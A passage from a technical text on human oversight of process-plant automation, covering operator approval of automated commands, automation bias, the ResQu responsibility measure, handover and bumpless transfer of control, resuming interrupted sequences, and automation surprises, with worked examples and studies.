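At the slower rate, the temperature peaks at about 68.5 °C and the plan can tolerate a delay. The plan fails at rates above 15/17 (about 0.88) °C a minute, which includes the faster rate.

Under the 12-minute estimate, the plan would have passed at 1.2 °C a minute with half a minute to spare. Nobody knows these durations to the nearest half-minute, so a plan that works only with the optimistic figures should not go ahead on its own.

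Even without operator review, the plan would take too long, because the field task and the cooling need 14 minutes and only 12.5 remain. The remaining choices are to cut the feed or let the SIS trip the reactor. If the operator cuts the feed after one minute, the reactor has 13.8 °C of margin left, and the full 17-minute plan becomes possible if the cut slows the rise to about 0.8 °C a minute. Before requesting approval, the software should calculate whether the plan can finish in time. Otherwise, the operator may spend three minutes reviewing a plan that was already too late.

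### What the operator needs to see

A screen that shows only "Start P-2: recommended" lets the operator agree with the software but not judge the plant's condition independently. To do that, the operator needs the raw readings, the alternatives to the recommended action, the effect of doing nothing, and what remains uncertain.

| Information | For P-2 at 14:11 |
|---|---|
| Raw readings | Reactor at 65.5 °C, rising 0.5 °C a minute; no flow at FT-2; PG-2 at 2.0 bar, read by the field operator at 14:10 |
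| Alternatives | Cut the feed; begin a controlled shutdown |
| Doing nothing | The SIS trips the reactor at about 14:30 |
| Uncertainty | No sensor shows HV-2's position, and one person's report is the only evidence that it is fully open |

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give reasons for including this much. Automation cannot reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong, so people need to see its output next to other data that might contradict it. They also want displays to distinguish data that the automation has from data that only people have. In this example, only the field operator can hear the pump and feel the handwheel.

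Jalaeian and colleagues also rank displays by how forcefully they intervene, from showing data, through highlighting and recommending, to stopping the user's work or taking control. They advise using no more force than necessary, because a recommendation can change how people think about a problem, for better or worse. An approval request already interrupts the operator, so it could at least show the readings before the recommendation. Jalaeian and colleagues drew their 14 rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them with practitioners, but they say the rules still need empirical testing.

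### Experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The experiments closest to the cooling-pump problem use a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, and analysed data from 87. They divided the participants into four groups. The first had paper procedures and no alarm prioritisation. The second had alarm prioritisation, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth also had AI decision support.

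The AI predicted a failure before the alarm, named its cause, and gave a shortened procedure with an exact value for the controller. Participants who agreed acknowledged the suggestion and then made the change themselves.

Each participant handled three faults. Two involved falling pressure in the methanol tank, which participants could correct from the console. In the third, cooling failed in the heat-recovery section and set off a flood of alarms. Only a field operator could make the repair, which would supposedly be complete after 18 minutes. Until then, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down.

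| Support added | Tank faults | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Fewer alarms in one fault | Fewer runs reached the reactor's high-temperature limit |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one fault | No clear improvement |
| AI decision support | Faster reaction and recovery in both faults, with fewer alarms | More alarms acknowledged, but no clear improvement in the outcome |

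The AI helped with the simpler faults. The paper also reports better "overall performance" on these faults, but it based that score on recovery time, so the score does not show a separate benefit. The failure rate did not differ significantly between participants with and without AI in any scenario.

More surprisingly, alarm prioritisation was the only addition that significantly reduced failures in the hardest scenario (*p* = 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100). The study made almost a hundred such comparisons, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. Still, it is plausible that an operator in an alarm flood benefits more from fewer distractions than from additional advice.

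Abbas and colleagues used the same simulator with 47 participants and compared on-screen procedures with and without AI support. The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, set the controls more accurately and reported less workload. But it scored lower on situation awareness and overall performance, and the final state of the plant was about the same in both groups. The paper's abstract reports increased situation awareness, but the detailed results show that it was lower in the group with AI than in the group without. Eye tracking showed that participants with AI looked at the suggestion more than at the procedure during critical alarms, which may be one reason for the lower scores.

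Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report the same trade-off in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. Performance improves, but they think situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system. The three papers share a simulator, scenarios and several researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier nuclear experiment in which 32 graduate students used decision support to identify the right abnormal operating procedure. The support cut both errors and decision time by 25 percent. But Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it could not have detected a loss of awareness like the one in the formaldehyde plant.

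### Accepting wrong advice

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as optimal throughout their experiment, so participants were right to follow them. This design could not show whether participants would have noticed bad advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence. In an approval gate, it appears as over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. An operator who approves 98 percent of proposals may be judging them perfectly or not reading them, so a high approval rate does not show whether the operator is relying on the machine appropriately.

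Experiments outside process control show that wrong advice misleads people, including people who know the subject. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public answered questions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its suggested label, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the public 76 percent. Participants who saw no suggestion did better on the same questions. This comparison is more informative than the percentages, which include mistakes that people would have made without help.

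Over-reliance can also grow with practice, as it did in an experiment reported in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, where participants repeatedly used an AI that gave complete recommendations. This is worrying for a control room, where an operator may see the same kind of request for years.

Adding an explanation may not help the operator catch a wrong recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A fluent explanation of why P-2 should start could have the same effect, because it would sound just as convincing if HV-2 were shut.

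### Measuring how much the operator contributes

Companies sometimes treat an approval as proof that the operator was responsible for the result. The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model is a way to test that claim by measuring causal responsibility, which is the person's actual contribution to the outcome. Douer and Meyer distinguish this from role responsibility, which covers the duties a person has been given.

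The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let *Y* be the system's recommendation and *X* the operator's choice, which the plant then carries out. The operator's share is

Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the operator will choose, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. The share that remains is 0 if the recommendation always determines the choice and 1 if the choice is independent of it.

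Suppose the software recommends "start" and "do not start" equally often, and the operator follows each recommendation 90 percent of the time. *H*(*X*) is then 1 bit and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is about 47 percent. If the operator follows the recommendation 99 percent of the time, the share falls to about 8 percent.

An operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100 percent, so a high share does not mean good judgement. This problem does not arise in the model, where the operator is rational and knows how accurate the system is, but real people may behave differently.

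Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students do a simulated quality-control task. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated classification. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was.

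| Participant's own accuracy | Light's accuracy | Optimal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

Participants with poor information and an accurate light contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better by following the light. This is under-reliance, the reverse of automation bias, so designers cannot assume that operators will always trust a system too much. The conditions may explain some of the difference, because participants saw after every decision whether they were right, and 40 percent of the items were defective. A control-room operator may go months without seeing a wrong proposal.

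### The dairy operator

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies ResQu to a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full container as empty, and if the operator believes the signal and presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

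Each container empties 4.8 times a day, so only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that 90 percent of the time they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average. Going to look costs 750 shekels if the container turns out to be empty, because the 15-minute trip delays production.

Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks the container is still full. The operator's memory is nine times as likely to give that answer when it is right as when it is wrong, which raises the chance of a false alert from about 0.025 percent to 0.225 percent. The expected costs are:

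- Flush: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels
- Go and look: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

The operator should flush the container despite the doubt. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the recommendation fully determines the operator's choice and the ResQu share is zero.

Operators in one factory could be blamed both for trusting the alert system and for checking it. Researchers described to staff a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert during a busy morning and the factory lost 10,000 shekels of milk. A control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held that person fully responsible. In another case, the operator doubted an alert, went to look and found the container empty. Most of the staff thought the check was reasonable, but the supervisor, the financial officer and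 a production worker still blamed the operator for the delay.

The researchers describe these interviews as anecdotal, and only five people took part. The calculation also leaves out a valid point the managers made. In the first case, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts four hours. A phone call would have taken much less time than a 15-minute inspection, but the model's only options are "flush" and "go and look".

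### Does a signature make the operator responsible?

A signature shows that someone with the authority to approve an action did so, but as the dairy example illustrates, it cannot establish how much that person contributed to the decision. If the operator had no information beyond the system's own, or no time to use it, the software had in effect made the decision before the operator signed. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly argue that people with too many other tasks will be held responsible for automated actions they could not have controlled.

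A low ResQu share does not clear the operator of responsibility either, because it is an average over many decisions and is weak evidence about any one of them. In the equal-recommendation example, an operator who overrules the software once in a thousand decisions has a share of about 1 percent, even if that one refusal prevents an explosion.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events. The first compares the belief a rational person would form from all the evidence with the beliefs they would form from the system's information alone and from their own information alone. The closer the combined belief is to the one based on the system's information, the smaller the human share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable the action was by dividing the modelled probability of choosing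 it by the modelled probability of choosing the best available action. A score of 1 means that the operator chose the best action given the information available, even if the outcome was bad.

These questions are more useful to an investigation than "who clicked approve?" Suppose P-2 runs dry. If the field operator had reported HV-2 fully open and PG-2 read 2 bar, approval was reasonable. If the field operator had radioed that the wheel had jammed halfway and the control-room operator approved anyway, approval was a poor decision and the human contribution was large. The approval record would look the same in both cases unless it stored what the operator knew. Legal duties are separate and still apply when the operator's causal share is low.

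### Keeping approval from becoming routine

The best argument for requiring approval is that operators often have information the software lacks. They talk to field operators, know about unfinished maintenance and may recognise a faulty gauge. They can also refuse unnecessary actions, which were common in Alhazmi's tests.

The main objection to operator approval is that it becomes a habit. The dairy figures show that operators may have a sound reason for this. When a system is wrong once in 4,000 times and checking takes a lot of time and effort, checking every request can be a greater burden than the occasional error. If operators approve without checking, the approval step delays the process and gives others someone to blame, but it adds little protection.

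Whether an operator's doubt justifies an inspection depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of checking. With the dairy's other figures unchanged, an inspection would be justified if a wrong flush cost more than about 333,000 shekels, 66 times the actual loss. An accident at a chemical reactor could easily cost that much. A position sensor on HV-2 would make checking almost free, and the software could then do it without involving an operator.

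Where approval is worth keeping, the simplest improvement is to ask operators for it less often. Software can drop proposals that the plant does not need and group minor ones by stage. The pilots' objection to checking every recommendation supports this approach, and the benefit of alarm prioritisation in the formaldehyde plant loosely supports it too.

How the request is presented may also help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence made participants better at following it when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong. Having the AI ask questions had a similar effect. For P-2, the screen could display the question "What did PG-2 read after HV-2 was opened?" before showing an approve button. The study did not involve control rooms, and operators who answer the same question every day could come to do it as automatically as clicking a button. A confidence figure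 also helps only if it is accurate, and software that wrongly registers HV-2 as open may report very high confidence.

A plant can test its approval step by including wrong proposals in simulator training. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that such tests must count both the errors people catch and the correct output they leave alone. Suppose 4 of 40 proposals are wrong. An operator who approves everything is right 90 percent of the time but catches none of the errors. One who refuses everything catches all 4 errors but blocks 36 good actions. If trained operators with realistic workloads cannot do much better than the operator who approves everything, the plant should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

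## Passing control to the operator and back

When the control-room operator approves a command, the software still runs the procedure. At other times the operator has to take over some or all of the work and later give it back. The smallest transfer is a single manual step, such as opening valve HV-2, after which the software continues the sequence. The operator may also switch a control loop to manual and set its valve directly. In the worst case the whole automated function fails, and the operator has to do everything it was doing.

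### What to hand over

Whoever takes over needs to know what the automation was doing and what it left unfinished. The table applies this to the cooling-pump example. An override is a temporary command or block that replaces the normal one.

| Item | One manual step | A control loop | The whole function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step | Step 5, open HV-2 | None, so give the setpoint and the recent trend | The last step that the software confirmed |
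| Completed and unfinished actions | P-2 checked; HV-2 not yet open | Valve still moving towards 70% | Commands sent but not confirmed |
| Active modes | P-2 on "remote" | Temperature loop in manual, feed loop in automatic | The mode of every loop and pump involved |
| Overrides | The block on starting P-2 | Any interlock that is forcing the valve | Every block, including any that failed with the software |
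| Time limits | Report within 12 minutes | Time until the reactor reaches 75 °C | The same, plus the expiry of any approval |
| Authority | Field operator for HV-2, control-room operator for P-2 | Control-room operator | Control-room operator |

The software cannot produce this list after a crash, so it has to save the list somewhere else as it runs. The overrides need particular care. Step 1 of the HV-2 procedure blocks the start of P-2 to protect the field operator. If that block exists only inside the procedure software, a crash removes it, and someone could start the pump while the field operator is standing next to it. The block should be in the BPCS, where it would survive the crash.

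Control should pass only when the new holder accepts it. If a temperature loop drops into manual and the screen only displays a message, the operator may miss it, leaving nobody in control of the temperature. If the operator and the software both have control, the operator may close a valve and the sequence may open it again. It is safer for the software to offer control, wait for the operator to accept, and show on the screen who has it. If nobody accepts, the software keeps control where it still can. Otherwise, it moves the equipment to a preset safe position and raises an alarm.

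### One manual step inside a running sequence

A sequence can handle a manual step by pausing until the field operator reports back, but the plant keeps operating during the pause. The reactor keeps warming while the field operator walks to HV-2, and other branches of the procedure may still be sending commands. The control-room operator therefore needs to see which actions are waiting for the field operator and which are not.

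Nuclear plants in the Nordic countries have long used such sequences in their turbine automatics, which start up and shut down the steam turbine. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, describes a system at Ringhals 2 in Sweden that issues commands in the correct order and checks whether the plant carries them out.

Hurlen, Fernandes and Bloch studied these systems in *Lessons learned from case study on procedural turbine automatics in nuclear industry* (2024), which followed a 2021 paper led by Hurlen on digital displays in the same plants. In Fernandes and colleagues' summary of the work, a typical system had about 6 sequences, 15 to 20 main steps and 50 to 70 sub-steps, with preconditions, required actions and end conditions. The researchers interviewed 19 participants from five control rooms in two countries and ran tests with them.

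The operators were apprehensive about the automatics. They described several cases in which the system surprised them when they switched from manual back to automatic operation. If a sequence stopped partway, they found it hard to work out what to do. They also had trouble coordinating the automatics with other control-room tasks, and the automatics were hard to update when operating procedures changed.

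The summary does not explain the surprises, but one likely cause is that the sequence does not account for changes the operator makes to the plant during manual operation. Suppose an operator opens a drain valve by hand, but the sequence's current step requires that valve to be closed. On the return to automatic, the sequence closes it at once, which is correct according to its logic but baffling to the operator. The software could prevent the surprise by listing the sequence's first few commands before the operator hands control back.

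The updating problem also affects handovers. If engineers have revised the written procedure but not the automatic sequence, the message "stopped at step 31" may send the operator to the wrong instruction. The handover message should include the action and the unmet condition as well as the step number.

A sample of nineteen people cannot show how often these problems occur, and the researchers had reason to collect complaints because they were looking for design improvements. But *Levels of Automation and User Control*, an earlier evaluation of a nuclear turbine system, found something similar. Under manual control, operators felt more in control but were slower and less accurate, and they struggled to divide their attention between the task and the rest of the plant. With more automation, they struggled to follow the sequences and lost their place in the procedure. An operator who has lost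 track before an interruption will find it harder to take over afterwards.

### Taking over a control loop

A control loop can suddenly disturb the plant when it returns to automatic, even though it has no steps to lose track of. Suppose a controller with a setpoint of 60 °C adjusts a valve on the reactor's cooling-water pipe. The reactor is at 63 °C, and the operator has switched the controller to manual and set the valve to 70 percent open.

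In automatic, a common type of controller calculates the valve opening *u* as

*u* = *b* + *K*<sub>p</sub>·*e* + *I*

The bias *b* is a fixed starting value, here 50 percent. The error *e* is the temperature minus the setpoint, here 3 °C. The gain *K*<sub>p</sub>, here 2 percent per degree, sets how strongly the valve responds to the error. The integral term *I* builds up while the error lasts, which lets the controller remove an error that the other two terms would leave in place.

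Bumpless transfer means choosing the starting value of *I* so that the automatic output equals the manual one at the moment of the switch:

*I* = *u*<sub>manual</sub> − *b* − *K*<sub>p</sub>·*e*

In this case *I* = 70 − 50 − (2 × 3) = 14 percent, and the valve stays at 70 percent. If the integral term started at zero, the output would be 50 + 6 = 56 percent, and the valve would close by 14 percentage points while the reactor was too hot.

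The opposite jolt can occur because some badly configured controllers keep adding to the integral term while the operator has control. If that term grows by 1.2 percentage points a minute at an error of 3 °C, ten minutes in manual would raise it from 14 to 26 percent. The valve would then jump to 82 percent on the return to automatic.

Bumpless transfer smooths the valve signal, but the operator cannot tell from a smooth switch what the controller will do next. Some controllers keep the old setpoint while in manual mode and bring the temperature back to it when automatic control resumes. Others make the setpoint follow the measured temperature, so the error is zero when automatic control resumes and the controller holds the temperature where it is.

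| | Setpoint stays at 60 °C | Setpoint follows the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Error on return | 3 °C | 0 °C |
| Starting integral term | 14% | 20% |
| Valve at the switch | 70% | 70% |
| What happens next | The valve opens by 1.2 points a minute while the reactor stays at 63 °C | The controller tries to hold the reactor at 63 °C |

An operator who sees the valve steady at 70 percent cannot tell whether the controller will cool the reactor to 60 °C or hold it at 63 °C. An operator who expects cooling might wait several minutes before noticing that the controller is holding the temperature steady. The screen should therefore show the setpoint that will apply after the switch to automatic control and the direction in which the valve will move.

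The formula also affects only the signal. If the valve has jammed at 20 percent, like the hydrogen vent in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, even a bumpless transfer leaves the cooling at 20 percent while the signal stays at 70 percent.

### A late takeover in an air-separation plant

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident at a plant in Nanjing, China, in which the operators took over late and then struggled. The plant separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon and supplies oxygen to a steelworks. An advanced controller was changing the plant's oxygen output, using a model to predict how the process would respond. One of the controller's most important measurements read about 2.6 percent too low, so it took the wrong actions.

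The operators did not understand the controller's odd behaviour and left it running. They switched it off only when an indicator of nitrogen blockage, a disturbance in the columns that purify argon, fell below 97 percent and set off an alarm. Their manual control was then slow and inefficient, and the indicator fell below 92 percent, the level at which the plant has to stop production immediately. During the six-hour accident, the plant discharged a large amount of argon, and its oxygen was far below the required purity, which seriously affected steelmaking.

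Bumpless transfer would not have solved this problem, because manual control would still have started from the valve positions the controller had chosen based on a false reading. The operators also needed to know which measurements the controller relied on and whether an independent measurement disagreed with them.

According to Yang and colleagues, an operator at this plant typically makes 80 to 100 adjustments to change the oxygen output by 5 percent, and has 20 minutes to do it, which works out to one adjustment every 12 to 15 seconds. Someone who takes over halfway has to keep up this pace while working out what went wrong.

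Taking over only one part of the job does not necessarily make it easier. In a training exercise on the plant's simulator, a novice controlled only the valve for the oxygen product while software handled the other nine adjustments. The oxygen flow did not rise in step with the flows of air and nitrogen, and the argon columns became unsteady. When a plant's loops affect each other this strongly, an operator taking over one of them needs to know what the neighbouring loops are doing.

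### Losing the whole automated function

The operators in Nanjing had a working control system when they switched the controller off, but a procedure system may fail while operators are using it to keep track of dozens of steps. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study of such failures at a training simulator. The study used the procedure system for the AP1000, a nuclear reactor design with a highly digital control room. The system shows live plant data alongside the procedure, checks whether steps are satisfied and marks the operator's place.

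The researchers introduced three failures. In one, the system evaluated steps incorrectly. In another, it stopped correctly tracking the operators' place in the procedure. In the last, the whole procedure system went down and the operators had to return to paper.

Fernandes and colleagues report that the operators always checked the steps themselves, whatever the system indicated, but sometimes didn't notice when its indications were wrong. When the place-keeping or the whole system failed, some operators struggled to remember which step they had reached. The researchers see this as a hint that operators can rely too much on automatic features.

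That explanation accounts better for operators losing their place than for their missing indications. The operators checked every step, so they were not simply trusting the system. They may have seen what the screen led them to expect, a known risk with Type 2 systems. If so, telling operators to check more carefully would help less than having them read FT-2 and enter the value before the software displays its evaluation. The study did not test this remedy. It was small and exploratory, meant to identify topics for later research, so it shows that these errors happen but not how often.

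A record kept outside the procedure system would help the crew find its place after a crash. In a startup with 60 commands in six stages, the operator could mark a paper copy at the end of each stage. The crew would then have to reconstruct at most one stage from the plant's readings. Marking every step on paper would repeat much of the work that the system was supposed to remove.

Partial failures can be harder to recognise than a total loss, and NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) covers both. Its main worked example is a nuclear plant's digital feedwater control system, including faults that remove automatic control of the valve that regulates the flow. A first draft of the report appeared in 2010, and its guidance entered the NRC's control-room guidelines in 2020.

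In the cooling-pump example, if only the procedure software fails, the BPCS still shows the reactor temperature and can start P-2, so the operator can continue from a paper copy. If the BPCS fails too, the operator may have no console from which to start the pump. A plant needs a separate fallback for each case, and the operator should be told at handover which one applies.

### Resuming an interrupted sequence

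After any of these transfers, the simplest way to resume is to continue from the step where the sequence stopped. This is unsafe because the saved step records where the software was, and the plant may have moved on. Before it resumes, the software should do the following:

1. Send no commands until the check is complete.
2. Read the plant again, including equipment states, modes, overrides and measurements. Ask a person about anything that no sensor shows, such as the position of HV-2.
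3. Compare the plant with the state expected before the interrupted step and the state expected after it. Also recheck any earlier step whose effect still matters.
4. Recalculate the time limits and cancel approvals given before the interruption.
5. Propose whether to continue, repeat, skip or abort, and show the next command. Take control back only when the operator agrees.

If an operator takes over at step 10 of the HV-2 procedure, just as the software is sending the command to start P-2, the right decision depends on the software's next reading of the plant.

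| What the software finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| P-2 is running and FT-2 reads 45 m³ an hour | Continue with the next step |
| P-2 is stopped, and the field operator has just confirmed that HV-2 is open | Repeat the step, after a new approval |
| Someone has restarted P-1, and it is supplying enough water | Skip the step if the control-room operator authorises it |
| P-2 is running but FT-2 reads only 10 m³ an hour | Abort, stop P-2 and go to the shutdown procedure |

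Repeating a step is safe only if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Start P-2" meets this condition, but "Add 50 kg of solvent" does not, because repeating it adds another 50 kg. If the operator added 30 kg by hand before returning control, the software has to measure what is in the vessel and add only the remaining 20 kg.

Later steps may depend on the effect of a skipped step, so the software should find those steps before the operator authorises the skip. The procedure also has to specify a safe state for an abort and how to reach it. Stopping all commands may be fine for a tank that is filling slowly, but a reactor without cooling keeps heating up.

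Operators sometimes leave the sequence on purpose. Fernandes and colleagues mention an incident in May 1998 at Civaux 1, one of France's N4 reactors, in which operators chose to take actions the current procedure did not require. The computerised system did not allow for this, so they had to work outside it and lost time. A system that lets operators record the deviation, act and then go through the same resumption check would probably delay them less.

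Bisio and Bloch (2023), in *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant*, explored a tool that ran most of a procedure automatically and stopped when a disturbance interfered with the next steps. Their research group at Halden, Norway, connected it to a full nuclear simulator. As Fernandes and colleagues recount, operators liked the automation for long sequences in normal conditions but tended to take back control in more critical ones. They valued the automatic stop and the information about what had caused it, because knowing where the procedure had stopped helped them diagnose the problem.

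In an early round of sessions, each operator got a short introduction and then worked with both the tool and a paper copy of the procedure. Most first checked the tool against the paper, then put the paper aside once the tool had behaved as expected. In a later round, operators got to know the tool as a group, and none used the paper. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as trust building faster, though they note that the sessions were not designed to study trust.

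Not following along on paper may be good for everyday work, but it removes a safeguard. If the tool had crashed, operators who had stopped using paper would have been in the same position as those in the AP1000 study who could not recall their step. The Halden sessions were exploratory and tested only minor deviations, so they do not show how well operators would recover from a crash.

### Practising takeover

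Skill at manual control fades without use, as Bainbridge warned, so operators have to practise taking over. In an analysis of accidents cited by Yang and colleagues, 40 percent of human errors were failures to act and 31 percent were delayed actions. Training therefore has to cover the decision to take over as well as what to do afterwards.

A training system developed after the accident in Nanjing is built around a controller similar to the plant's own. The system first demonstrates a change in oxygen output. It then shares the adjustments with the trainee, gives advice on request, and can take over if the trainee gets into difficulty. In its last mode, the "troublemaker", it runs the plant automatically and makes deliberate control errors. It may aim for the wrong targets, move the valves out of step, or act on a false measurement, as the real controller did. The trainee has to decide whether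 to keep trusting it or take control, ideally before an alarm sounds.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of training software on manual control, but with only one trainee in each group. They chose two novices of similar skill. The software trained one, and the plant's chief operator trained the other. Each took 27 tests of manual control, scored out of 100 for safety, purity, speed and energy use. The software's trainee was behind for the first eight tests and ahead from the ninth. Over the last six, that trainee averaged 91.7 points and the chief operator's trainee averaged 85.3.

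This difference was measured with the troublemaker switched off, so it does not show how the trainees respond to deliberate errors. A second experiment used the troublemaker to test both trainees on three tasks. The software's trainee took over sooner on every task and scored higher. Even so, the shortest delay between an error and a takeover was 114 seconds, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the plant's slow response. A delay that long would use almost two of the three minutes available in the HV-2 job.

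Each group had only one person, so the results could reflect a difference between two people. Yang and colleagues plan to recruit more. All three tasks in the second experiment contained an error, so a trainee who distrusted the controller and took over at the slightest doubt would have done well. In a real plant, where the controller is usually right, that habit would cause needless disturbances. The troublemaker has one normal mode and nine faulty ones, so if it picks each equally often, trainees see a fault nine times out of ten.

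A fairer test would mix a few faulty runs into many normal ones and count unnecessary takeovers as well as late ones. It should also include the return to automatic, which caused the surprises in the Nordic plants. For example, trainees could change a valve by hand and then predict the sequence's first command before giving control back.

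## Automation surprises in process control

The Nordic turbine automatics surprised their operators when control returned from manual to automatic. Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. The idea comes from aviation, and it explains fewer plant accidents than one might expect.

### From cockpits to control rooms

By the late 1980s, computers could fly an airliner for most of a route, and pilots sometimes could not tell what the computers were doing. *Automation Surprises* (1997), a handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, uses the term for cases in which an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way the crew did not expect. Woods and Sarter also wrote that surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command,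 the operator's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

A 1992 crash near Strasbourg is a standard example of an automation surprise. The Airbus A320's autopilot could fly a descent at a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. The crew probably meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees but left the autopilot in vertical-speed mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 people died.

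Process plants also have modes, and they nearly always meet the first of Woods and Sarter's conditions, because control loops are designed to act without waiting for a command. Unlike a pilot, who follows one aircraft, a control-room operator may supervise hundreds of loops and cannot follow each one.

### Four explanations for one surprise

The temperature loop's setpoint followed the temperature while the loop was in manual, so the loop now holds the reactor at 63 °C when the operator expects 60 °C. The operator's surprise has at least four possible explanations.

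| Explanation | What happened | What it suggests changing |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | The operator knows that some loops keep the old setpoint and others don't, but is wrong about which setting is active | The way the screen shows modes |
| Wrong mental model | The operator does not know that a setpoint can follow the temperature | Training |
| Poor feedback | The screen does not show the setpoint that now applies | The information on the screen |
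| Ordinary sense-making | The operator takes the steady temperature for a normal delay, until it has lasted too long | Cues that challenge a plausible explanation early |

An investigator could defend any of these explanations for the same event, and they overlap, since an operator with a poor screen is more likely to mistake the system's mode. The choice still matters because it affects whether the plant retrains the operator or redesigns the display.

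The sense-making model differs most from the others. On this account, people always have some explanation of what is going on. They fit new readings into it and give it up only when too many readings don't fit. Being wrong for a while is normal, so a surprise can occur without anyone being careless. The model is hard to refute because almost any event fits it after the fact.

Global Chance's *1986-2006*, a list of French nuclear incidents from a group critical of nuclear power, includes a 1994 incident at Bugey 5 that helps explain why people sometimes fail to be surprised. While the reactor was shut down, the water flow at its main pumps and the current drawn by their motors fluctuated for eight hours, a possible sign that the pumps were deteriorating. Nobody intervened, because the staff thought the situation was "normal and safe". The manual was wrong, and the operators had no specific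 training for the task.

### What a survey of pilots can settle

De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), used a field survey of airline pilots to compare two models of why automation surprises happen. In the first, surprises come from the individual pilot's thinking, because the pilot relies too much on the automation and fails to check it. In the second, the sense-making model, understanding depends on the whole system of people, displays and automation. The pilots' answers fitted the sense-making model well.

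De Boer and Hurts, who published results from 200 Dutch pilots in 2017, estimated that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than a tenth of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state. Most cockpit surprises are therefore harmless, and a theory based only on accidents would miss them.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that surprises are mainly lapses of attention, and the same may well be true in plants. But pilots can only report surprises they noticed, so a survey misses the times when the automation did something unexpected and nobody realised. This is a particular problem for plants, where a fault can stay hidden for hours.

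The figure of three a year does not apply to process plants either. Airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft, with standard modes and regular simulator training. Plants are often unique, and their operators may have no simulator. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* cites a survey of 107 automated British sites, of which only 3 percent had a training simulator and 23 percent had a specific programme to train control-room operators in control procedures and emergencies.

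### A fault hidden by a control loop

The NRC's leaking tank is an example of masking, in which a controller compensates for a fault so well that the variable it controls looks normal. Masking ends when the valve saturates, meaning it is fully open or fully closed and the controller can compensate no further.

In this invented example, a strainer in the reactor's cooling-water pipe clogs. The valve opening is *u*, the share of the normal cooling that still gets through at a given opening is *η*, and the reactor temperature is *T*. In normal running, the valve is half open, the cooling water is at 20 °C and the reactor is at 60 °C, so *u* × *η* × (*T* − 20) = 0.5 × 1 × 40 = 20. If the reaction keeps producing the same heat, this product has to stay at 20. From 02:00, the clogging lowers *η* by 0.1 an hour.

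| Time | Cooling left (*η*) | Valve opening | Reactor temperature | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 1.00 | 50% | 60 °C | Clogging begins |
| 04:00 | 0.80 | 63% | 60 °C | |
| 06:00 | 0.60 | 83% | 60 °C | Shift change |
| 07:00 | 0.50 | 100% | 60 °C | Valve saturates |
| 07:33 | 0.44 | 100% | 65 °C | High-temperature alarm |
| 08:00 | 0.40 | 100% | 70 °C | |
| 08:22 | 0.36 | 100% | 75 °C | SIS trips the reactor |

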